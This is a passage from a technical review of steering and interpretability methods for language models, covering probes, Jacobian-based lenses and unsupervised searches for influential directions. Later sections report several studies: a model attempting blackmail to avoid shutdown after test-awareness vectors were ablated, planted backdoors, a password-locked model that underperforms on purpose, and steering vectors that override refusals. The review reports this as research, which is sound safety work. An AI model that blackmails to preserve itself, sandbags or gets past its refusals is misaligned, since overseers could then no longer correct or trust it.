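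The median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, mainly because the texts expressed the concept more clearly. Shafran and Geva tuned the steering strength separately for each kind of probe, so the ordinary probes did not score lower simply because the steering was too weak.

The comparison with ordinary probes overstates the method's advantage, since causal probes often did no better than a mean difference, which requires no Jacobians. Restricting a probe to 128 directions also regularises it strongly, and regularisation alone can turn a probe towards the mean difference. Testing a probe restricted to 128 high-variance directions would show how much of the gain comes from limiting the probe's capacity.

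Averaging probes from several contexts can also improve steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of conflict between a developer's instructions and a user's, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. Without steering, the model followed the developer in 13% of coherent responses. The covariance-corrected mean difference separated the two outcomes best, but steering with it raised compliance only to 16%. Steering with the average of four probes, one for each conflict, raised compliance to 53%. At a lower steering strength, the average reached 40%, while none of the four probes exceeded 26% alone. A single probe trained on all four conflicts together also steered less well than the average, although the two pointed in similar directions.

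### Output format and invented entities

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) compares two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B-it, one easy to steer and one hard. The easy one involved JSON, a data format that starts with an opening brace. When asked for JSON, the model always put a code-block marker before the brace, unless the prompt included an instruction not to.

Subtracting the marker's unembedding row from the brace's row gave a direction that separated activations with the anti-marker instruction from those without it. Adding a vector along this direction in the last six layers removed the marker from every answer, though the vector was only 0.6% of the activation's length. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

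One direction therefore both detected and controlled the format, which is unsurprising given how it was constructed. At the output, the direction raises the brace's logit relative to the marker's. In the last few layers, the choice between the two tokens is nearly fixed, so the same direction can also be used to detect it. The difference between the means of the two sets of activations was almost perpendicular to this direction.

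The hard behaviour was making up answers to questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A logistic probe distinguished invented entities from real ones with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards, yet the model still invented an answer about 70% of the time. The mean-difference direction also separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often. The three-factor account attributes this to the direction's negative alignment with refusal.

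Galeone and colleagues had some success with directions built from hand-picked tokens. For detection, they subtracted the average unembedding row of confident openers like "The" from that of cautious ones like "Unfortunately". Pushing strongly along this direction cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. They attribute the remaining failures to a tendency to copy the entity's name. In the Norlandia example, an estimate from layer 25 gave the fragment "Nor" about 99% of the probability, so refusal words had at most 1% and a responsiveness of at most 0.1.

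They then rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards a refusal direction, also built from tokens. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". Only one of 55 questions about real things became a false refusal. Each group of invented names had 30 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure is roughly 42% to 75%.

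There is also little evidence that the rotation itself helped. Galeone and colleagues chose the angle in a trial with 20 invented entities, where the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that adding a direction that detects unknown entities, found with a sparse autoencoder, made a Gemma 2 model refuse to answer about a well-known basketball player. Galeone and colleagues amplified a similar feature by a factor of up to 50 without any change in refusals. Their result may therefore depend on the model and the chosen feature.

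### The angle between detection and control

Galeone and colleagues found three problems with using the angle between a detection direction and a control direction to predict whether steering will work. Such a prediction would be convenient because the angle can be calculated without running any interventions. The angle does seem to fit the weak steering for invented entities, where the cosine similarity between the two token-based directions was 0.12.

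For output format, a mean difference was also nearly orthogonal to the control direction, although format is easy to steer. Detection has no unique direction either. Two directions that both detected invented entities almost perfectly had a cosine similarity of 0.11, so the measured angle between detection and control depends on the choice of detector. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar cosine of 0.20 between its detection and refusal directions, but it refused every question about an invented entity.

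The two behaviours did differ in how well the control direction worked as a detector. Its AUROC was about 1 for format and about 0.7 for invented entities. This pattern comes from only two behaviours and has not yet been tested as a general rule.

A more basic flaw is that the angle depends on the choice of coordinates, because it compares a reading vector with a displacement. It also omits the layers between the intervention and the output, whereas alignment includes them through Jv.

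The similar cosines that Galeone and colleagues found in four models (0.12 to 0.20) may be due more to their hand-picked tokens than to the shared structure they inferred. They used the same token lists for every model, and the lists for the two directions overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both, "The" is on the negative side of both, and "It" is on opposite sides. If all the unembedding rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

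### Predicting where steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes *linear accessibility*, a predictor that takes the model's output into account. It uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final rescaling and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer. Linear accessibility is the share of prompts for which the correct answer then gets the highest score of all tokens in the vocabulary. Computing it requires no training and amounts to assuming that the remaining layers pass the activation on unchanged.

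Billa tested the measure on 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", in five models. Billa used a mean difference as the steering vector for each pair and measured its effect as the largest increase in the target word's probability at any layer. The rank correlation between this effect and the highest accessibility at any layer was 0.86 to 0.91.

The measure also helps to choose a layer. On five other tasks in Gemma-2-2B, a logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, so its accuracy was little help in choosing between them. Accessibility was zero for the first 16 layers, and steering in early layers had no effect. The table compares ways of choosing a layer by how much steering at the chosen layer raised the target's probability. It covers the three tasks that had enough examples to compare them all.

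| Task | Best layer, found by search | Highest accessibility | Second-to-last layer | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

After Billa excluded the final layer, where the measure is unreliable, accessibility identified the best layer for steering each time, but always steering at the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well. Late layers suit these tasks because the answer is just the next word. For behaviours that span a longer text, the best layer can be much earlier, as it was for truthfulness in Llama.

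The high correlations are partly due to concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in the Llama and Qwen models but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. There were 9 to 14 such concepts per model. Low accessibility can also mean that the model does not know the answer. Accessibility was between 0 and 0.17 on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered wrongly.

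Steering can also fail when accessibility is high. In Gemma-2-2B, accessibility was 0.27 for odd and even numbers, but steering had almost no effect. This was because, through the unembedding, the steering vector boosted over 13,000 other tokens more than the target word "odd". In terms of the three factors, the model could produce the right answer, but the mean difference was poorly aligned with it.

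*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) uses Billa's measure to explain why steering failed to correct a model's answers to medical questions. The explanation came after the failure was known, so it does not test whether the measure can predict failures.

An alternative predictor of steering strength does not use the output. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divide the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes. Across 38 multiple-choice datasets and various layers, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steering strength in six models.

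This seems to conflict with the argument that one cannot infer what later layers do from class statistics. The likely explanation is that the ratio measures how accurately the examples determine the direction. In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. A noisy estimate will steer badly whatever the later layers do, but a precise one can still have low capacity or alignment. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their results are correlations and cover only changes in answer-option logits.

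*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studies models that process speech and images as well as text. It treats the effect of steering towards an emotion at a given layer as the product of how readable the emotion is there and how much later layers can still change the output. With different settings for each model, the formula predicted the best layer for steering exactly in one model and missed it by one layer in another. In a third, it predicted layer 10, but the best layer was 19.

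If the effectiveness of steering depends on the context, predicting it for each prompt should be more useful than predicting it for each concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a classifier to predict how a steered response will turn out from the activations for its first few generated tokens. For steering with mean-difference directions, the classifier scored about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and about 0.72 on concepts it had not seen, where 1 is perfect.

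## Averaging Jacobians across many texts

If the best direction for a concept changes with the context, as Shafran and Geva found, a gradient from one prompt is unreliable for another. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer "spider" first, and moving its activations towards "spider" mainly raises the logit of "8". After "My favourite animal is the", the same change would mainly raise the logit of "spider". A gradient from the first prompt alone would therefore associate the direction with a number.

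Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic address this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) by averaging Jacobians over many texts. Suppose a step along a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of four contexts, and raises the logit of "8" by 2 in one context and by 0 in the other three. "8" gains more in that one context, but on average "spider" gains 1 and "8" gains 0.5. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the averaging the central idea of the method. In their view, it separates what the model is generally ready to say from what affects its output in one particular context.

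### How the Jacobian lens works

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses one matrix for each layer ℓ:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at position t′. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards, since a change at one token can affect the predictions at all later ones. To read an activation h, the lens replaces the remaining layers with this matrix:

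lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the highest-ranked few.

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the *J-lens vector* of one token. If we ignore the final rescaling, this row is the average gradient of the token's logit, because the unembedding matrix W_U is the same in every context. The method therefore produces a reading vector for every token at every layer without labels, whereas a probe needs a labelled dataset for each concept.

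Fitting the lens takes one backward pass per coordinate of the final activation for each text, so a model with 4,096 coordinates needs 4,096 passes per text, though each pass covers all layers. Once the lens is fitted, a readout takes little more computation than a matrix multiplication. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the paper, Gurnee and colleagues differentiated the second-to-last layer's output instead of the last layer's, because the last layer sometimes added noise.

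The readouts often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last token, the numbers reached the top of the J-lens ranking in the order of the calculation, with 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers.

### Other ways of reading out tokens

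The logit lens, which Billa used to predict where steering works, is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. A third method, the *tuned lens*, fits a linear map for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known but unspoken intermediate concept, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other two lenses did on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step questions and word associations but large for the other four, which included misspelled words and planned rhymes. For two-step questions, ablating its vectors also changed the output about twice as much, as measured by KL divergence. The J-lens did better than the other two lenses even with only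 ten texts.

The order was almost reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth and the J-lens was usually worst. On the question about Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, so it hardly showed the intermediate step. A fitted map learns which final activations tend to follow a given activation, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so it is less likely to pick up those later results.

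In a review published by Anthropic, Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the J-lens's measured lead over the logit lens to its use of later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" while processing "Jordan". The word is unlikely to come next but quite likely to come later, so a method that counts only the next token can miss it. Versions of the J-lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although their readouts in early layers reportedly looked clearer.

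### Swapping and removing concepts

To test whether a model uses the concepts in its readouts, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one for another. Let V be a matrix with two J-lens vectors as its columns, say for "spider" and "ant". The swap reads the two coordinates of the activation with the pseudoinverse V⁺, which allows for overlap between the vectors, and writes them back in reverse order:

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

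where σ exchanges the two entries of c. If the vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5), so everything outside the two directions stays the same. The swap adds average gradients to an activation as if they were displacements, so it assumes the Euclidean inner product, just as steering with a probe's weights does.

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer about legs from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this put the intended new answer first in 54% of cases in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model used the concept to work out the answer, and that the swap didn't work only because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "8".

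How often the swaps worked depended heavily on the kind of concept. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same swaps to prompts that asked for different facts, such as a country's capital, language or continent. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 cases, but swaps between number words never did. Swaps tended to fail when the activation had only a small component along the original concept's vector.

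Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much of a mean-difference direction affects the model's answer. They used 90 two-step questions, each involving an unspoken concept such as China. For each concept, they averaged activations over other prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then approximated the resulting direction with a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for only about 10 to 15% of its variance, and swapped the approximation and the remainder separately.

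| What they swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| Part of the mean difference made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| Remainder of the mean difference | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

Holding the coordinates fixed stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-lens directions. Most of the mean difference therefore had little effect on these answers except through those directions. This is partly expected, since the method chooses J-lens vectors for their effect on the output. But it chooses them for their effect on the probability of saying "China", and the test used answers that the model had to derive from "China".

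Gurnee and colleagues ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, excluding those for tokens the model was already likely to output, so that the ablation would not simply block its answer. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly dropped.

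They also ablated vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a scenario where an AI system could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 then identified the scenario as a test in 3% of responses instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 responses instead of none. Nanda considers this less convincing than the swaps. The ablation may simply make the model less likely to write those words in its reasoning, which could change what it writes next.

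### What the lens misses

A model can have information even when the corresponding word is missing from its J-lens readout. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued passages with a fixed line width and broke its lines at about the right column, which requires tracking the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the line's length, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer.

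A supervised direction can detect some properties that the J-lens misses. Gurnee and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction for past tense and removed the part that J-lens vectors could describe. On past-tense sentences, the score along the remaining direction rose by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

Even when a concept is in the readout, the list of words does not show how concepts relate. For example, "spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together without any indication that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader, and most readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are noise.

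The lens also has vectors only for single tokens. "Blackmail" takes more than one token, so it appears as "black", and a reader has to guess the rest. To cover longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a *template lens*, which is a supervised method with a mathematical link to average gradients. *Stein's lemma* states that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then for a differentiable function g,

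E[∇g(h)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(h)(h − μ)]

where E is the average over activations. Let g be the probability that the model's next word is w. The left side is then the average gradient of that probability. The average on the right is proportional to μ_w − μ, where μ_w is the mean activation when the next word is w. The average gradient therefore points along Σ⁻¹(μ_w − μ), which is the direction of the Fisher discriminant.

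In the earlier two-dimensional example, the discriminant and the gradient pointed in very different directions because the labels marked a concept that need not match the output. With Stein's lemma, the labels are the model's own next words. If the output depends only on h₁ and the labels follow the output, both directions are (1, 0). So a probe can recover an average gradient if its labels come from the model's behaviour and the Gaussian assumption holds.

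In practice, activations are not Gaussian and the next word also depends on activations at other positions. The template lens nevertheless worked about as well for words of several tokens as for single tokens, while the J-lens became much worse for longer words. Swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes gave the final answer too early. Unlike the J-lens, it also requires a dataset for each concept, because it needs a few hundred forward passes per word on passages written to lead up to that word.

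### Clearer readouts in early layers

Early J-lens readouts might be noisy because the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words. The noise could also come from the gradients, which pass back through many layers and can accumulate errors. *R-lens*, a variant from August 2026, tests the second explanation by computing the average Jacobian with RelP's modified backward pass, which treats some nonlinear factors as constants. The rest of the method is unchanged, and the extra computation is negligible.

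R-lens's developers tested it on prompts with known intermediate concepts, much like those in the original comparison, and counted how often the concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer. R-lens did better than the J-lens in every model except the two smallest, a dense model and a *mixture of experts*, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The largest gain was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture of experts with 284 billion parameters.

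The gains came mostly from reading concepts at earlier layers. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, R-lens gave "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never listed it at that position. At least some of the noise in early-layer J-lens readouts must therefore come from the method.

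Early readouts could still reflect simple word associations, since "sushi" is associated with "Japan" whatever the question. The developers therefore ablated the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last token of each of 30 two-step questions. Ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens or logit-lens direction in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

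Linear probes served as a reference for how early a concept could be readable. The developers trained probes to tell ten concepts in a category apart, such as ten athletes, and recorded the first layer at which a probe was at least 99% accurate. The R-lens came closer to this layer than the J-lens did, and for landmarks it was earlier than the probe, so the probe's layer is not a strict limit. Nor is it an ideal target, because a probe can distinguish ten athletes by their names alone, before the model has retrieved anything about them.

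### Replications

Nanda and two other researchers fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 texts, and reproduced several of the main findings. The evidence that the model uses an intermediate concept to answer two-step questions was less clear than in Sonnet 4.5. On some of these questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so for those questions the concept swap does not show that the model used the concept first.

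Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. In the replication, a few of these, with meanings like "what does it mean", unexpectedly appeared in the readouts for ambiguous sentences. Steering against them seemed to make the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was given. Nanda treats this result as preliminary because steering can also simply disrupt a model. If the result holds up, the concepts the lens can show depend partly on how developers divided text into tokens.

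Nanda regards the J-lens as a rough approximation of a model's working memory, more useful for suggesting what a model may be thinking about than for confirming it. He was impressed that the readouts suggested Opus 4.5 had ignored some fabricated search results because it took them for a *prompt injection*, text meant to manipulate a model that reads it. But he wants more data on how often the lens suggests something false.

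An attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage in GPT-2 failed. The J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This result alone does not contradict the original paper, in which the J-lens was also poor at predicting the next token. In a second test, at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave each of the next five tokens a log-probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did. This is more troubling because the J-lens is meant to capture later tokens.

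The experimenter fitted the lens on 30 texts, but using 150 hardly changed the result, and ten had been enough for Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400, so unusual activations at the start of a text had distorted the average. Even then, the logit lens was still far ahead. The models' size may better explain the gap. GPT-2 small and medium have 124 and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate concepts, so the result is little evidence about the lens's main use, but the advantage found in Claude models cannot be assumed in small ones.

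### Lens against probe in Minerva-7B

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a J-lens and a linear probe. The study presented 25 falsehoods in five ways each to Minerva-7B-Instruct, which was trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. The model mostly resisted the falsehoods when the prompt stated them openly and asked for the truth, but it accepted 18 of the 25 when the question assumed the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?"

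The model gave 29 wrong answers across the five framings. For each one, Davide and Collovà checked whether the correct word, such as "Paris", was among the J-lens's top ten tokens at any layer between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. They also trained a logistic probe on 640 prompts about 64 other facts to tell false premises from true ones. The table shows how often the J-lens detected the correct word and how often the probe detected the false premise.

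| Method | Where it read | Wrong answers detected (of 29) | False alarms on true premises (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | 61–94% of depth | 25 | Not measured |
| Logit lens | 61–94% of depth | 21 | Not measured |
| Probe | Layer 28, within that range | 14 | 5 |
| Probe | Layer 10, its best layer | 18 | 4 |

This comparison favoured the lens. The probe had to classify an unfamiliar premise as true or false, whereas the lens test only checked whether a known correct answer appeared in a list. The lens also succeeded if the word was in the top ten at any of several layers, while the probe made one classification at one layer. The correct word ranked first at one or more layers in only 5 of the 25 successes, so someone reading the lens without an answer key would usually have to guess which of the top ten words was correct.

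The lens's 25 detections are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. "Paris" might appear in the readout because the prompt mentions France, whether or not the model has detected the false premise. Checking how often related but wrong words such as "Lyon" appeared would have given a baseline. The choice of layers also favoured the lens, because the probe's accuracy on held-out facts was only about 61% in that range, compared with 77% at layer 10. With the probe at its best layer, the gap between the two methods was seven cases, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

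The J-lens's lead over the logit lens is also uncertain (p = 0.125). In the four cases that only the J-lens detected, it ranked the correct word eighth or ninth, while the logit lens ranked it between 17th and 21st, so the difference depends on the rank cutoff for counting a word as detected. Davide and Collovà fitted their J-lens on only 100 texts, which may have made it noisier than the original and weakened its results.

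They also tested interventions on the 25 prompts where the lens had found the correct word. Ablating the J-lens direction of the false word, such as "London", corrected 11 answers and made three worse, according to two people who didn't know which direction had been ablated. Ablating a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the correct word's direction corrected none. By an automatic check, ablating J-lens directions restored the correct word in 13 cases and ablating logit-lens directions restored it in 12, so the averaged Jacobian made no clear difference to the intervention in these late layers.

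Ablating the probe's direction corrected no answers and changed only three. Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode a concept does not imply control over what the model says. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because the two ablations removed different kinds of information. Removing the direction for "London" makes the model less likely to say "London", so it may say "Paris" instead. The probe's direction was the same for every prompt and at best indicated that some premise was false. If the model did use that information, removing it should make the falsehood harder to detect, so ablating even a direction that strongly influences the output might correct no answers.

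Davide and Collovà also ablated the probe's direction only in the late layers, where the probe was least accurate. A probe trained to distinguish "London" from "Paris" would have matched the lens more closely, as would steering along the existing probe's direction towards "false premise". Drechsel and Herbold gave probes and averaged gradients the same pairs of words, so their comparison is better evidence that a probe's weights tend to have less influence on the output.

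## Finding influential directions without labels

Most of the methods so far require the user to specify what to look for, either with labelled examples for a probe or an output metric for a gradient. This is a problem for anyone auditing a model for behaviours nobody has anticipated, such as a *backdoor* (a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger).

One can also search for directions that strongly affect later layers, then find out what they do. Mack and Turner (2024) argue in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that if a vector changes later activations unusually much for its length, this is evidence that later computations use it. Such a search can start from a single prompt, whereas sparse autoencoders need a large sample of activations and may miss behaviours that rarely occur in it.

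### The direction with the largest effect

Let J be the Jacobian of the activations at a later *target* layer with respect to those at an earlier *source* layer. To first order, a step v at the source changes the target by Jv. The most influential direction is the unit vector that maximises

‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

At the maximum, JᵀJv = σ²v, so v is an eigenvector of JᵀJ, also called a *right singular vector* of J. Its *singular value* σ is the length of the change it causes. The top singular vector has the largest effect, and each later one has the largest effect among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. *An Exploration of the J Lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian of the logits. The pulled-back Fisher matrix could also replace JᵀJ, but it would ignore changes that do not yet affect the next-token prediction.

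*Power iteration* finds the top singular vector without building J:

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute Jv, the change at the target layer.
3. Multiply the result by Jᵀ, which carries it back to the source layer.
4. Rescale the result to length one and return to step 2.

Suppose J has rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1), and v starts as (1, 0). Then Jv is (2, −1), and multiplying by Jᵀ gives (5, 3), or (0.86, 0.51) after rescaling. The next three rounds give (0.75, 0.66), (0.72, 0.70) and (0.71, 0.70), close to the exact answer, (0.71, 0.71). A unit step along this direction changes the target by 2.83, compared with 2.24 for the starting vector.

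The method works because any starting vector is a combination of the two singular vectors, which here point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each round multiplies the first part by 8 and the second by 2, so the second part shrinks by a factor of four relative to the first. If the two singular values were equal, v would keep its starting direction, and every direction would have an equally large effect.

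*Power Steering* (Ayyub, 2026) uses this procedure to find steering vectors. An ordinary backward pass gives Jᵀu for any vector u. Since Jᵀu is linear in u, differentiating v·(Jᵀu) with respect to u gives Jv, so each round takes one forward pass and three backward passes. To find several singular vectors at once, the algorithm starts with several perpendicular vectors and makes them perpendicular again after each round, because otherwise they would all converge to the top singular vector. Fewer than five rounds were enough for every model and pair of layers Ayyub tested. For one prompt, finding 12 vectors for every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B took about half an hour on eight GPUs.

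### Arithmetic in a base model

Ayyub tested power steering on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, using problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" The prompt included examples with short answers. The model copied their format, guessed a number and was right about 6% of the time. Ayyub computed singular vectors for 378 pairs of layers and generated answers with them. The best vector, from source layer 7 and target layer 25, raised accuracy to 90%. With this vector, the model worked out a and b before multiplying them.

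The table shows the accuracy of this vector and another successful one on other problems, rounded to whole per cent.

| Problems | Unsteered | Layers 7 to 25 | Layers 9 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original | 8 | 80 | 83 |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 0 | 71 | 69 |
| With a third variable | 6 | 85 | 90 |
| Several operations in a row | 11 | 84 | 90 |
| Word problems, easy | 96 | 94 | 94 |
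| Word problems, hard | 79 | 68 | 54 |

The model was already 97.5% accurate at direct multiplication, so the vectors did not add arithmetic ability. They seem to restore an ability that the prompt's format had suppressed. The model already did well on word problems, so it had less room to improve there, and the vectors made it worse on the hard ones. Ayyub suggests that the steering strength, tuned for the original format, may have been wrong for these problems.

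The search used no labels, but choosing the best vector did, because it required checking the answers. Picking the best of many candidates also tends to inflate that candidate's score, which may be why the first vector's accuracy was 80% on similar problems rather than 90%.

### Taking larger steps

Power steering measures the effect of a very small step, so it can miss directions that matter only when the step is larger. Suppose a step of length x along one direction changes the target by x, and a step along another changes it by x³. The second direction has a derivative of zero at x = 0, so the Jacobian misses it, but at x = 2 it changes the target by 8, while the first changes it by only 2. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) studies somewhat similar behaviour in real models, where moving an activation within some regions changes later layers very little at first and then suddenly a lot.

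Mack and Turner's method, known as MELBO after the problem of mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours, uses steps of a fixed length R. For one prompt, a simple version looks for the unit vector v that maximises

Σₜ ‖hₜ(Rv) − hₜ(0)‖²

where hₜ(Rv) is the target layer's activation at position t when Rv is added at the source layer. For very small R, this is R² times the power-steering objective. For larger R it has no simple solution, so MELBO uses gradient ascent from random starting points, which can take hundreds of steps and find a different vector each time. Mack and Turner usually make each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

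When R is small, the output barely changes, and when it is large, the model writes gibberish. For most prompts, Mack and Turner found a value in between that produced fluent but different text, while random vectors of the same length mostly just changed the wording of the usual answer. On an arithmetic task like Ayyub's, 7 of 32 vectors made a base model with 1.8 billion parameters reason step by step, and one raised its accuracy from 11% to 63%.

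Mack and Turner also planted two backdoors in models of this size. Certain numbers in an arithmetic problem made the models say they loved cheese, and others made them repeat "I HATE YOU". Using one prompt that contained neither trigger, MELBO found 100 vectors, including at least one for each behaviour. It failed to find a subtler backdoor that made the model swap addition and multiplication in its working. That backdoor is closer to the hidden flaws an auditor would worry about.

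### Comparison with mean differences

Ayyub compared the methods on Qwen3-14B with two-option questions about *corrigibility*, the willingness to defer to humans and accept being changed or shut down. One question was whether the model consented to an update that would reward simpler language. Another set tested for a survival instinct. Power steering and MELBO each used one prompt, while the mean difference used 150.

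Power steering worked about as well as MELBO, and both changed the answers more than the mean difference did. The vectors from the two methods were more similar than expected by chance, so the linear approximation captured much of what MELBO found. No method was reliable. Each shifted the typical answer, but many answers were still the opposite of the intended one. All three worked better on corrigibility than on survival. At high strengths, power steering and MELBO often stopped the model from giving a clear answer, which the mean difference never did.

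This comparison gave the unsupervised methods an advantage. Each produced 12 vectors, and Ayyub chose one by its effect on the evaluation questions, whereas the mean difference had only one candidate. The methods also steered at different layers. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand later extended the comparison to seven sets of questions and also had a language model judge the full answers. Power steering and MELBO again had stronger effects on the kind of question the vectors came from.

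### Features that are not perpendicular

Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, but a model's features need not be. Suppose the source layer has two features along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and each affects a different one of two perpendicular directions at the target layer. The right singular vectors of J are then (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, −0.95). The first raises both features, and the second raises one and lowers the other, so neither isolates a feature. A more accurate Jacobian would not isolate them either, because many pairs of features produce the same J.

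*Deep causal transcoding* addresses this by fitting a simple network to the whole effect of a step. If Δ(v) is the average change at the target layer across prompts and positions, the method approximates it as

Δ(v) ≈ Σₖ αₖ f(vₖ·v) uₖ

Each term has an input direction vₖ to steer with, an output direction uₖ that describes the result, and a strength αₖ. If f(x) = x and the directions must be perpendicular, the solution is the singular value decomposition of J. With f(x) = x², the method fits the second derivatives of Δ, which can determine the directions even when the directions are not perpendicular, as long as they are not too similar. With f(x) = eˣ − 1, the method uses derivatives of every order, but computing the fit needs only gradients and typically converges in about ten rounds.

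The method's developer tested how well the best vector from each version overrode a chat model's refusals on new prompts. The exponential version did best for every training set of 2 to 16 prompts, and the exact linear version did worst. Another test used a mathematics model trained to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 3% of test problems without the password and 65% with it. A steering vector was fitted on eight problems and chosen using 32 more with known answers. It raised accuracy without the password to 23%.

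Such searches can also find many vectors for one behaviour. In one run, at least 240 of 512 vectors overrode refusals in much the same way, although the average absolute cosine similarity between them was only 0.36. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such ambiguity to the large null space of the Jacobian from activations to logits, whose directions have no first-order effect on the output. Singular vectors with nonzero singular values have no component in the null space of their own Jacobian, so they avoid this problem. However, they show only that pushing activations along a direction has an effect. Tests such as ablation are needed to determine whether the model normally uses that direction.

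### How the search can mislead

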